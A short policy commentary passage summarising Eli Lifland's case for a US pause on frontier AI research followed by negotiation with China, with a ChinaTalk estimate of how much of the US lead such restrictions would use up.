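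Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He names MIRI's draft as one deal it could seek. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China.

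Taking the first step may set the United States back less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that American restrictions on compute or automated research would use up part of the US lead over China, but probably not all of it. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.
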